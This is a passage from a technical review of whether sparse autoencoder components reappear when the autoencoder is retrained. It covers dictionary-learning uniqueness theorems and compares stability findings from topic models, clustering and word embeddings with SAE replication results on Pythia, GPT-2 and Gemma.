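Sparsity excludes most rotations. If every input activates just one component, the data lie on lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of a component. If two components are active at a time, the data lie on planes, one for each pair that occurs. The plane for components A and B meets the plane for A and C in a line along the direction of A. The different combinations in which a component occurs can thus determine its direction.

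This works only if different sparse codes give different data. The usual requirement is the spark condition. For a dictionary D and any two codes z and z′ with at most k nonzero entries,

$$Dz=Dz'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad z=z'.$$

The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition is that every set of up to 2k components is linearly independent. The earlier example of two axes with a third component halfway between them violates this condition for k = 2.

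Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition and enough varied data determine the dictionary. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active components per input, must be the same one apart from order and scale. The core of the proof is a counting argument. Take many inputs that activate the same k components. A rival dictionary of m components can code each of them with one of

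$$\binom{m}{k}$$

sets of k components. If the number of inputs is more than k − 1 times the number of these sets, at least k inputs must share a set. When those k inputs are sufficiently varied, they span the whole subspace of the original k components, so the rival set must span it too. Once the subspaces match, the places where they intersect determine the single components.

The number of inputs that this argument requires grows very fast. For 16 components with three active, as in the small test by Song and colleagues, the theorem requires 940,800 inputs. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, reduced this to 17,936, fewer than the 50,000 that the test used. For an SAE with 16,384 components and 64 active, their formula gives more than 10¹⁸⁶ inputs. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer inputs may be enough.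 If the codes are drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer's result requires only 2,240 inputs in the small case. But at the scale of real SAEs, no training set comes close to meeting the requirements of any of these guarantees.

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that when the noise in the data is small enough, the error in the dictionary grows at most in proportion to it. They also showed that not every combination of components has to occur. If the components are arranged in a circle and only groups of k neighbours are ever active together, m combinations are enough. This works because the combinations containing a given component have no other component in common.

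Recovering the dictionary doesn't always require the spark condition. In one of their examples, the sixth component is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The first plus the third then equals the sixth minus the fifth, so two codes with two active components produce the same data. But if only neighbours on the circle occur together, the first and third never do, so this ambiguity doesn't arise and the dictionary is still recoverable.

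Their theorem also covers learned dictionaries that are somewhat too large. For example, if 16 true components form a four-by-four grid and each input activates one row or one column, a learned dictionary of 18 components must contain at least 14 of the true ones. When several components are active at a time, the guarantee no longer holds once the dictionary is twice the true size. Dictionaries that large can still come close to the true components, as Song and colleagues' did. In a real model, nobody knows how many true components there are, or whether there is a true number at all.

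The spark condition is weak in practice because it counts components that are almost dependent as independent. Almost every dictionary satisfies it when the activations have at least 2k dimensions, and GPT-2 has 768, well above the 128 needed for k = 64. But if two components point in nearly the same direction, a small reconstruction error is enough to shift activation from one to the other.

Two stricter conditions depend on how close the components are to being linearly dependent. The first uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two components. If μ(2k − 1) < 1, every set of 2k components is linearly independent. For k = 64, this requires all absolute cosines to be below 0.008. No dictionary of 16,384 components in 768 dimensions can meet this requirement, because Lloyd Welch's 1974 bound implies that some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.035.

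The restricted isometry property looks at groups of components instead of pairs. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code z, with δ below 1. The length of a code and the length of what it reconstructs can then differ only by a limited factor. If the property holds for codes with 2k active components, and two codes with k active components both reconstruct an input to within ε, they are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.28. Checking the property directly would mean testing every possible group of components, which is out of the question for a large dictionary.

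### From a stable dictionary to stable codes

These conditions matter because retraining can recover the same dictionary exactly without the codes being uniquely determined. The impossibility theorem of Nelson and colleagues uses a small construction in a plane. Suppose that the dictionary has components along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two more along (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). A restaurant review at (3, 2) can have the code 3 and 2 on the first pair, or 2.98 and 0.75 on the second. Both codes have two active components and no reconstruction error, but they share no components. An encoder could consistently use either pair, and neither the reconstruction loss nor a comparison of dictionaries would reveal the difference.

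The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and the one in the proof is artificial because all its components lie in a single k-dimensional subspace. But trained SAEs show a similar gap. In ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched components had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, yet only about 40% of the components that were active in either run on a given input were active in both.

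For a positive result, Nelson and colleagues weaken the restricted isometry property so that it covers only combinations of components that occur in the data. A dictionary has the approximate restricted isometry property if, for every pair of inputs, the inequality holds for all codes that use only components active on at least one of the two inputs. The dictionary may then contain nearly dependent components, as long as no two inputs together activate all of them.

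The theorem compares two SAEs that both have this property and both reconstruct every input with a small error. For each component, the data must include two combinations that share only that component. Within each combination, the strengths of the k activations must also vary in k independent ways. Then a single reordering of one SAE's components, with some sign changes, brings both its directions and its codes close to the other's. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

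The proof uses the same geometric argument as the older results. Inputs that share a combination of components lie near a flat patch, and the second SAE must cover them with its own patch at almost the same angle. If two patches of the first SAE meet in a single component, the corresponding patches of the second also do. This pairs the components of the two SAEs, and the match between their codes follows from this.

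Nelson and colleagues found a gap in an early version of the proof when they formalized it in the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. The proof requires the varied inputs to share a combination in the second SAE as well as in the first, which the early version did not guarantee. They fixed the gap with a stronger assumption about the spread of activations. Lean has checked the resulting error bounds, but the step that derives varied inputs from the new assumption has only a conventional written proof.

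Today's SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For inputs of length 1, the conditions require a reconstruction error of at most about 1/(24√k), even with the best possible dictionary. At k = 40, this limit is less than 0.007. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M with k = 40 had a typical error of about 0.4. The guarantee also covers only the data distribution on which the conditions hold. New inputs may combine components that never occurred together before, and the codes for those combinations may be ambiguous.

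### Why two runs disagree

Sometimes the objective has several equally good solutions. The rotated Gaussian factors are the clearest example, and neither more data nor longer training would help narrow down the solutions. A dictionary of the wrong size causes a milder form of the problem, since runs can use spare components differently or, when there are too few components, may leave out different concepts. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 components on data from 800 true directions, the match between runs was only 0.60.

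They then divided the 800 directions into ten groups of 80, with the most common group occurring ten times as often as the rarest. Each group's share of the dictionary was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this rule, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 components and the rarest gets one or two. One reason components for rare concepts are less stable, then, is that a dictionary with enough room for a common concept can have almost none for a rare one.

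Disagreement can also arise when a best solution exists but training does not find it. Standard PCA algorithms reliably find the best axes, but SAE training adjusts the weights in small steps and can stop at a local optimum. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an idealized version of the SAE problem, with an activation penalty and no restriction on the encoder. It shows that if one describes a solution by the similarities between the codes of all inputs, only the limit on the number of components keeps the problem from being convex. In a convex problem, every local optimum is a global one. The problem becomes convex once the dictionary has N(N + 1)/2 components for N inputs. Real SAEs have far fewer components than this requires, since even 1,000 inputs would need 500,500.

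The encoder can also keep runs from agreeing. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs, modified to allow negative activations, on artificial data from 4,096 random directions. The runs agreed on directions at 0.93, but their sets of active components overlapped by only 49%. Replacing the single-step encoder with one that refines its code over several steps raised both figures above 99%, so the data had contained enough information to determine the components. On real activations, the same change improved reconstruction but made the runs less consistent. Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining disagreement there comes from optimization, but they do not rule out that their dictionaries were too small.

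Too little data is the third possible cause, and the eigengap example shows how it can go unnoticed. Repeating PCA on the same 10,000 points always gives the same axes, even if a new sample would rotate them by 20 degrees. Comparing seeds on a fixed data set therefore does not measure sampling error. Conversely, Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so differences between samples could not explain why the SAEs disagreed.

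To separate the causes, one can first compare runs with different seeds on the same data, then train on separate samples of increasing size. If the disagreement between samples falls to the level seen between seeds, more data will not reduce it further. If one run ends with a clearly higher loss than another, it stopped short of the best solution. Equal losses are harder to interpret, because the runs may have stopped at different local optima of similar quality.

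### Assumptions that may not hold for real activations

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs are pushed towards the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, because the architecture limits the number of active components to k and training reduces the reconstruction error. They add a round-trip property, under which decoding a sparse code and encoding the result should return the same code. If an encoder E does this for every k-sparse code, the spark condition follows, because Dz = Dz′ implies z = E(Dz) = E(Dz′) = z′. This may help explain why TopK SAEs are more consistent than ReLU SAEs. It is not a guarantee, since the reconstruction error stays well above zero and training tests the round trip only on codes the data produce.

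The assumption of exact sparsity is also doubtful. A TopK SAE uses the same k for a comma as for a rare technical term, although the model may represent different amounts of information about them. Some directions are hardly sparse. Dorrell cites a study of Gemma 2 that found components active on 10% to 50% of tokens, often in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell shows in an idealized one-dimensional case that when a quantity is above its minimum more than half the time, the loss is lowest if one component represents its high values and another its low values. Such a pair is then a repeatable product of the method, and an auditor should not take it for two separate concepts.

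All these theorems about sparse dictionaries assume that activations are sums of fixed directions. Dorrell considers it an open question whether neural networks represent information this way. Curved structures would not fit this assumption, nor would groups of directions that have meaning only together.

Hierarchies cause a different problem because they violate the requirement of varied combinations. Every labrador is a dog, so a component for labradors would never be active without the one for dogs, and no two combinations could have only the labrador component in common. Dorrell proves that a dictionary with separate components for "dog" and "labrador" cannot be optimal under the idealized loss, whatever the angle between them, unless they point in the same direction. This is because separate components incur a larger activation penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular and each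 has strength 1, representing a labrador takes 2 units of activation, while a single component halfway between them represents it exactly with 1.41.

The optimal dictionary therefore replaces the hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, such as "labrador" and "other dogs". Dorrell tested an SAE on GPT-2 and found that none of about 14 million pairs of components broke the theory's optimality condition on the kind of text used in training. Such categories may return in every run, since they are optimal for the data and the loss. But an auditor who sees the "other dogs" component active on poodles, terriers and spaniels may well name it "dog", even though it is inactive on labradors.

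## What did repeated runs of older unsupervised methods show?

Users of topic models, clustering and word embeddings found unstable components well before SAEs existed. Much of their work is now of historical interest, because language models have replaced these methods for many tasks. But the older methods use little enough compute to run hundreds of times, and researchers can test them on simulated documents whose true topics they know.

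### How a topic model arrives at its topics

LDA assumes that each word in a document was produced by drawing a topic from the document's mixture of topics, then drawing a word from that topic. If the mixture is 70% politics and 30% sport, about seven in ten words come from the politics topic. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and mixtures from the words.

A common fitting method, Gibbs sampling, first assigns each token to a random topic. It then goes through the tokens many times and draws a new topic for each one. For a token of word w in document d, the probability of topic k is proportional to

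$$(n_{dk}+\alpha)\,\frac{n_{kw}+\beta}{n_k+V\beta}.$$

Here n_dk is the number of the document's tokens currently assigned to topic k, n_kw is the number of tokens of this word assigned to topic k across all documents, and n_k is the total number of tokens assigned to topic k. All three counts exclude the token itself. V is the vocabulary size, and α and β are small constants. The first factor makes words in the same document more likely to share a topic, and the second makes occurrences of the same word more likely to share one.

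Early chance assignments can therefore reinforce themselves. If "goal" starts mostly in the same topic as "match" and "league", later draws tend to add more of its occurrences to that topic. After another random start, it may end up in a topic with "target" and "budget". Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, attribute the differences between runs to both the random starting assignments and the random draws that follow.

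### Some topics return and others do not

In *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018) fitted a 20-topic model 20 times to about 271,000 messages in which Firefox developers describe changes to the code. They sorted the resulting 400 topics into 20 groups and compared the top ten words of the topics in each group. Their preferred measure, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. It is 1 for identical lists and 0.51 for the same ten words in reverse order.

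The most stable group, about undoing earlier changes, scored 0.948. The least stable scored 0.335 and had generic top words such as "update", "add" and "changes". However, some of its topics began with "update" and "add", and others with "style" and "animation". The clustering had to assign every topic to a group, so the low score may come from combining two kinds of topic rather than from one topic that keeps changing.

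Rieger and colleagues developed a score for whole runs. They fitted 50 topics to 7,657 articles from *USA Today* and compared topics by their important words, meaning those that make up more than one in 500 of a topic's tokens. If five words are important in both topics and ten are important in at least one, the similarity is 5/10. An algorithm then groups the topics from all R runs, aiming for groups with exactly one topic from each run. A group g with t_r topics from run r gets the penalty

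$$U(g)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}|t_r-1|\cdot\sum_{r=1}^{R}t_r.$$

A perfect group has no penalty. With four runs, a topic on its own has a penalty of 0.75, as does a group that lacks a topic from one run. The stability score is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty if every topic stood alone.

Four runs on the newspaper articles had a penalty of 25 out of a possible 150, for a score of 0.83. The stable topics included the Trump–Clinton campaign and Olympic medals. Rieger and colleagues deliberately included one of the worst of 10,000 runs, and it produced four of the seven topics that had no counterpart.

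To remedy this, they fit many models and keep the prototype, the run with the highest average similarity to the others. Single runs had average similarities between 0.796 and 0.877. Prototypes chosen from 50 runs each had similarities to one another between 0.862 and 0.895, and choosing from only ten runs gave 0.842 to 0.880. A 2024 version of the method, *LDAPrototype*, also selects one run instead of averaging several, because averaging loses the assignments of individual tokens to topics.

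Selecting a prototype makes a result easier to reproduce but favours whatever is typical. The unusual run had a topic about terrorism with no close counterpart in the other three runs. A prototype would probably lack such a topic, whether or not the topic described something real in the articles.

### How reliable is a set of topics?

The usual check of a topic model's stability matches topics from two runs by the cosine similarity of their top-word probabilities, then reports the share of matches with a similarity above 0.7. In *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) criticize this check for using a fixed cutoff and ignoring the documents' topic mixtures. They suspect the cutoff comes from a rule of thumb for Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient that measures something else.

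They recommend McDonald's omega, which psychologists use to test whether several questions measure the same trait. Here each run takes the place of a question. For a single topic, the model treats its strength across documents in run i as a common factor multiplied by a loading λ_i, plus an error with variance θ_i. Then

$$\omega=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2+\sum_i\theta_i}.$$

For a full topic model, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use a version with several factors and combine estimates from the topics' words and the documents' topic mixtures.

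In a toy test with two topics, one run assigned nearly all of each document to a single topic, while another divided almost every document evenly between the two. This pair got a perfect score on the usual check. Its omega was 0.913, which is usually rated excellent, because the second run gave slightly more weight to the right topic in nearly every document. Omega also measures the reliability of all the runs combined, so it rises with the number of runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.5 and all loadings are equal, omega is 0.67 for two runs and 0.99 for 100. A single model is therefore likely to be less reliable than omega suggests.

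Schroeder and Wood-Doughty fitted LDA 100 times to 5,223 consumer complaints about cryptocurrency companies. Their main results give a reliability (omega) of 0.92 with 20 topics, 0.82 with 50 and 0.75 with 100. A case study in the appendix, on the same complaints, gives 0.644 with 20 topics and 0.386 with 50. They do not explain the difference, so the level of reliability is uncertain, but it falls in both sets of results as the number of topics grows.

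The case study also lists the top words of the three most prevalent topics in two runs. The lists share a few words with 20 topics and none with 50. This comparison probably exaggerates the disagreement, since a topic that ranks third in one run may rank tenth in another.

This instability does not always show up in accuracy. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used each run's topics to predict whether a complaint would get a timely response. With 100 topics, accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.87 across runs. But the weight of the word "transfer", summed over all topics, ranged from −81.7 to 49.8, so advice based on this weight about how to write a complaint could reverse from one run to the next. Some of this spread may come from the difficulty of estimating 100 related coefficients rather than from the topics themselves.

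### Agreement that misses the true topics

None of these scores can show whether the topics are correct. Magsarjav and colleagues tested this with their 50 simulated collections, each with 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The setting favoured LDA because the documents were generated the way LDA assumes, and most were almost entirely about one topic.

They compared topics in three ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of top-ten words that two topics share, divided by the number that appear in either list. If the lists differ by one word, it is 9/11, or 0.82. Rank-biased overlap also takes the order into account. Jensen–Shannon similarity compares the full word distributions P and Q through their average M:

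$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\|M)},\qquad D(P\|M)=\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}.$$

For each collection i, they took the mean and variance of the similarity scores m_i and calculated the distance from the ideal of a mean of 1 and no variance. Averaged over t collections, this is

$$\text{Instability}=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sqrt{(\bar m_i-1)^2+\operatorname{var}(m_i)^2}.$$

In practice, the variance barely affects the instability score, which is almost the same as 1 minus the average similarity. With a mean similarity of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the instability is 0.20002, compared with 0.2 if there were no variation.

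Magsarjav and colleagues calculated it once for similarity between fits and once for similarity to the true topics. The fits tended to resemble one another more than they resembled the true topics, and this gap was largest on full word distributions. On the top ten words, the gap was small for one kind of topic and absent for topics that shared no words.

That last result is hard to interpret because each of those topics gave the same probability to 100 words, which all tie for its true top ten. Magsarjav and colleagues do not describe how they broke such ties.

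A plausible explanation for the larger gap on full distributions is that all fits to one collection use the same random sample. A topic in these collections has about 20,000 tokens on average, so a word with a true probability of 1% should occur about 200 times, give or take 14. If it occurs 214 times, every good fit will put its probability near 1.07%, and all the fits will share the same small error. This can happen even if LDA produces no false topics. Comparing fits from different collections would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared sample, but the study compared fits only within each collection.

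The simulations also tested whether repeatability can reveal the number of topics. For most kinds of topic, instability dipped or levelled off near the true number, ten. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of over 18,000 real posts from 20 discussion groups, the two top-word measures also showed the most stability near 20 topics. The measure based on full distributions showed the most stability at 13, the smallest number tested.

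### Choosing the number of clusters by stability

The same idea has a longer history in clustering. K-means, the standard method, places k centres so that the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is small. The user has to choose k. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, describes the usual procedure for doing this by stability. For each candidate k, one draws several random subsamples of the data, clusters each of them, and measures how much the results differ. A common measure is the share of points whose cluster changes, after renumbering the clusters to match as well as possible:

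$$d(C,C')=\min_\pi\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{C(x_i)\ne\pi(C'(x_i))\}.$$

Here C and C′ are two clusterings of the same n points, and π is a renumbering of the clusters. Researchers then pick the number of clusters, k, that gives the lowest average difference. Differences tend to grow with k even in data without clusters, so many researchers divide them by the value for such data before choosing k.

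Four equal groups of points at the corners of a square show why this might work. Only k = 4 gives the same answer every time. With k = 2, some samples lead to a horizontal split and others to a vertical one. With k = 5, the algorithm has to divide one of the groups, and which one depends on the sample.

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this example depends on its symmetry. It proved that if the clustering objective has a single best solution, an algorithm that finds it becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, even if k is wrong. For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, but K-means has a single best solution for them at every k.

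In another of their examples, half the points lie evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. There are clearly two clusters. With k = 3, the best centres are either 2, 13 and 15 or 1, 3 and 14, and the choice between them varies from sample to sample. Now suppose that the first interval has 49% of the points and the second has 51%. An undivided interval has an average squared distance of 4/3 from its centre, and a divided one has 1/3. The two options therefore cost

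$$0.49\cdot\tfrac43+0.51\cdot\tfrac13\approx0.823\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.49\cdot\tfrac13+0.51\cdot\tfrac43\approx0.843.$$

Splitting the second interval is now the unique best solution. An ideal K-means would return it in about 55% of samples of 100 points, about 90% of samples of 10,000 and practically all samples of 100,000. With enough data, a three-cluster solution would pass the stability test even though the data have only two clusters.

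Von Luxburg later qualified this objection, because real K-means often stops at a local optimum. In the example, two centres that start in the first interval stay there, however much data there is. Different random starts then lead to different splits, which correctly suggests that three clusters are too many. With a suitable random start, K-means with three centres provably splits each of two well-separated bell-shaped clusters in about half the runs. With too few centres, the result can be stable or unstable. Von Luxburg expects using stability to choose the number of clusters to work for around ten clusters, but not for around 100.

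### Word embeddings and their changing neighbours

Researchers compare word embeddings from different runs by looking at which words are closest to a given word. They don't compare single coordinates because rotating all the word vectors together leaves the similarities between them unchanged, so a coordinate from one run has no fixed counterpart in another.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured how much a word's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between runs. They trained word2vec, a small neural network that predicts a word's context, three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*. On average, two runs shared four neighbours of "international", and only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists.

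Overlap was higher within one subject area than across areas. GloVe, which is based on counts of words that occur together, was more stable than word2vec. Rare words tended to be less stable, but frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation in stability in a regression covering many corpora and settings. In one collection, words of medium frequency ranged from very stable to very unstable.

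Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, separated the effects of the algorithm and the data. They trained 50 models with each of four algorithms on six collections, using identical data, the same documents in a new order, or bootstrap samples, which draw documents at random and can repeat some and omit others. Changing the order added little variation, but changing which documents were present added more, especially in small collections and those with long documents.

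In one collection of US appeals court decisions, the words closest to "abortion" concerned dates, viability and surgery in one run, but jails, visits and pain in a run on a second bootstrap sample. A historian or lawyer who saw only one of these lists could draw a detailed but wrong conclusion about how judges write. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over about 20 bootstrap samples.

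A changed list of nearest neighbors can also exaggerate the change in the embedding, since a tiny drop in similarity can move a word from tenth place to eleventh, so it matters whether the differences affect later uses. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) measures this effect as the share of predictions that change between models trained on two embeddings.

### Which lessons carry over to newer methods

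Any method that learns from a sample should be tested by varying the data as well as the seed. SAE comparisons that change only the seed, such as Paulo and Belrose's, don't vary the data, which was the largest source of variation in Antoniak and Mimno's experiments. Agreement between such SAEs could also partly reflect chance patterns in the data they share, as it probably does in the simulated topic models.

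Separate scores for each component are useful for SAEs too, but choosing a prototype run is less useful. Mantyla and colleagues could fit a topic model in under two minutes on a laptop, while training 50 SAEs for a large language model is expensive. A run's average similarity also doesn't much help an auditor who relies on one particular component.

Stability is a doubtful basis for choosing the size of an SAE dictionary. The clustering results that support using it this way involve small numbers of well-separated clusters, while SAEs have thousands of components that can be active together. Ben-David and colleagues' objection could also become more relevant as training improves, because an algorithm that always found the best dictionary would give the same result on every run at any size for which the best solution is unique.

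Researchers can usually compare the directions of two SAEs trained on the same base model without lists of neighbours, because both SAEs describe the same activations. They can likewise compare two topic models through their shared vocabulary. If the developer retrains the base model from scratch, direct comparison no longer works, because the coordinates of the new model's activations may have no fixed counterparts in the old model, as with word embeddings.

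## How many sparse autoencoder components return after retraining, and which ones?

When only the seed changes, between 30% and 92% of an SAE's components return, depending on the experiment. Much of this range comes from differences in dictionary size, sparsity and the definition of a returning component. Within a dictionary, common components return more often than rare ones, but frequency alone is not enough to predict whether a particular component will return.

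### Why the estimates differ so much

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 components each on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. They counted a component as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions agreed across the two SAEs, and 42% met this strict definition. On Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, two SAEs with 131,072 components each shared 30%.

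Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of a run's components had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every component had the same 42% chance of a counterpart in each new run, only about 1% would still lack one after eight comparisons (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some components must be far more likely to return than others. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. But nine runs are too few to show where it would level off.

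Song and colleagues reached a consistency of about 0.80 on the same base model. This figure is an average similarity (PW-MCC), not the share of components that returned, but that explains only part of the difference. In their best setting, the average was 0.82, even though 8% of the matched pairs had a cosine below 0.34 and another 9% had one between 0.34 and 0.58. Since no cosine can exceed 1, more than half of all pairs must have reached 0.7 to produce that average. Some of the remaining gap may come from the encoder directions, which Song and colleagues did not compare.

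Dictionary size probably matters more, since Song and colleagues used only 16,384 components. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested three sizes on text embeddings from a Google model, which represents each text by 3,072 numbers. For each size they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and counted one-to-one matches with a cosine of at least 0.7:

| Components | Active per text (k) | Share matched | Number matched |
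|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 55% | 17,856 |

As dictionary size increases, the share of components that return after retraining falls, but the number that return rises. A larger dictionary can therefore suit someone who wants as many repeatable components as possible, even though a component picked from it at random is less likely to return.

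Dictionary size affected stability differently across the several models and layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 components, the share of unstable components, those that reappear in at most 5% of other runs, fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Sparsity also contributes to the difference. Song and colleagues tried six values of k between 20 and 640 and reported results for k = 20, which gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with fewer active components agreed more. Training length cannot explain why Song and colleagues found more agreement, because longer training increases agreement and they used 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Paulo and Belrose used.

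### Is consistency a reasonable goal?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unlikely, but argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency and try to increase it. Interpreting thousands of components takes a lot of work, and researchers have to repeat it for every new SAE if the components do not return. Consistency is also useful evidence when the training data are private, because outsiders who cannot check a component against the data can still ask whether it appeared in several runs.

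Song and colleagues also answer the objection that researchers should study larger mechanisms inside a model instead of single components. They reply that a description of such a mechanism is hard to verify if the components it refers to change from run to run. This seems right for claims about particular components. But a researcher who only wants ideas about what a model might represent can still get them from a single run, as long as later tests do not depend on finding the same components again.

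The two groups disagree more about how to interpret the evidence than about the evidence itself. Even in Song and colleagues' best setting, about 2,700 of the 16,384 components had no partner with a cosine similarity above 0.58.

Choosing the settings with the highest consistency can also have a drawback. In an artificial test where each input contained eight of 40 true directions, Song and colleagues recovered the directions best with k = 8. Recovery got worse quickly below that value and slowly above it. They warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too small, so every run leaves out much the same things.

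### How much training do the components need?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. The components converged much more slowly. By Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared component, a BatchTopK SAE, which selects the largest activations across a batch of tokens, shared 2% of its components with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47%.

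Even at 5 million tokens, many components had a recognisable counterpart. Matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK components. But the partners' decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, so most pairs were far below the 0.7 threshold.

The SAEs in this experiment probably started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of ReLU components, and in two of them both components have the same number (2782 and 1507). With different seeds, fewer than one pair in 10,000 would have matching numbers by chance. A common starting point makes runs easier to match, so the shares might be lower with different seeds. The experiment also compares short runs with a long one, so it does not show how well two runs of equal length, whether 50 million or 500 million tokens, would agree.

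Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different seeds for the same number of tokens, at lengths from 10 million to 10 billion. The share of unstable components fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable components, those that reappear in at least 95% of other runs, kept rising, but more and more slowly. Longer training therefore makes more components repeatable, but it seems unlikely to make all of them so with this method and dictionary size.

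### What returned in 96 runs on GPT-2

The main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of which components return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 components and k = 64, on a billion tokens in the same order. About 52% of the components were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average reappearance probability was 0.75. In a second comparison, which covers several models, the shares were 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting. They do not explain the difference, so it is safer to treat the shares as roughly a half and a tenth.

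If a classifier used 20 components chosen at random, the expected number with counterparts in a new run would be 15. If all 20 came from the stable group, it would be at least 19. Knowing a component's group is therefore much more useful than knowing the average return rate for the dictionary.

The share of unstable components also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, with 16,384 components, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.5%. Pythia-160M did not show such a steady decline with depth. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement was similar across a model's middle layers and lower at the first layers and the last.

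Unstable components tend to be active less often. In the main experiment they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, a difference too small for frequency to separate the two groups cleanly. Paulo and Belrose also found that the components active least often tended to appear in only one run and those active most often in all nine, but many components without a counterpart were active more often than some that appeared in every run.

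Unstable components also respond more often to parts of words, and stable ones to phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the components. Among the descriptions that predicted activations reasonably well, "substring" appeared in 39% for unstable components and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. One typical unstable component responds to words that begin with "Tor", and one typical stable component responds to expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

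These differences are clear enough that GPT-5, after seeing 50 examples from each group, classified another 100 components with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Someone with only one trained SAE could use such a test as a first warning that a component may not return after retraining. But the test would probably be less accurate for the large group of components with intermediate stability, because all the descriptions came from the most and least stable ones.

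However, an accurate description does not make a component stable. The SAEs trained on a randomly weighted GPT-2 had some accurately described components but few stable ones.

### Why common components have an advantage

Peng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of frequency. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few fixed directions, one for each concept in the input, and that an SAE's dictionary is too small to hold all the concepts. Let p₁ be the share of inputs that contain the most common concept, p₂ the share for the next most common, and so on. They prove that a well-trained SAE with m components must recover concept i if

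$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The sum is the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common ones. If the SAE failed to represent a concept more frequent than C times that sum, its error would be too large for a well-trained SAE. Two runs that both meet the theorem's conditions must therefore both recover the most common concepts, whatever their seeds.

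The guarantee covers only a small part of a dictionary. Suppose a concept's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth concept is a hundredth as common as the first. The combined frequency beyond rank m is then proportional to about 1/m, and the condition holds up to a rank of about √(m/C). Even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee only 128 of 16,384 components. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the theorem helps explain why common components return but does not predict how many will.

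Their results on real embeddings fit the explanation. They checked which components of an SAE had a match in every larger SAE. For source dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 components, there was an 80% to 92% chance that a random component that passed this test was more frequent than a random one that failed. Frequency is therefore a good but imperfect predictor of which components pass in these SAEs.

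### Do some types of SAE repeat better than others?

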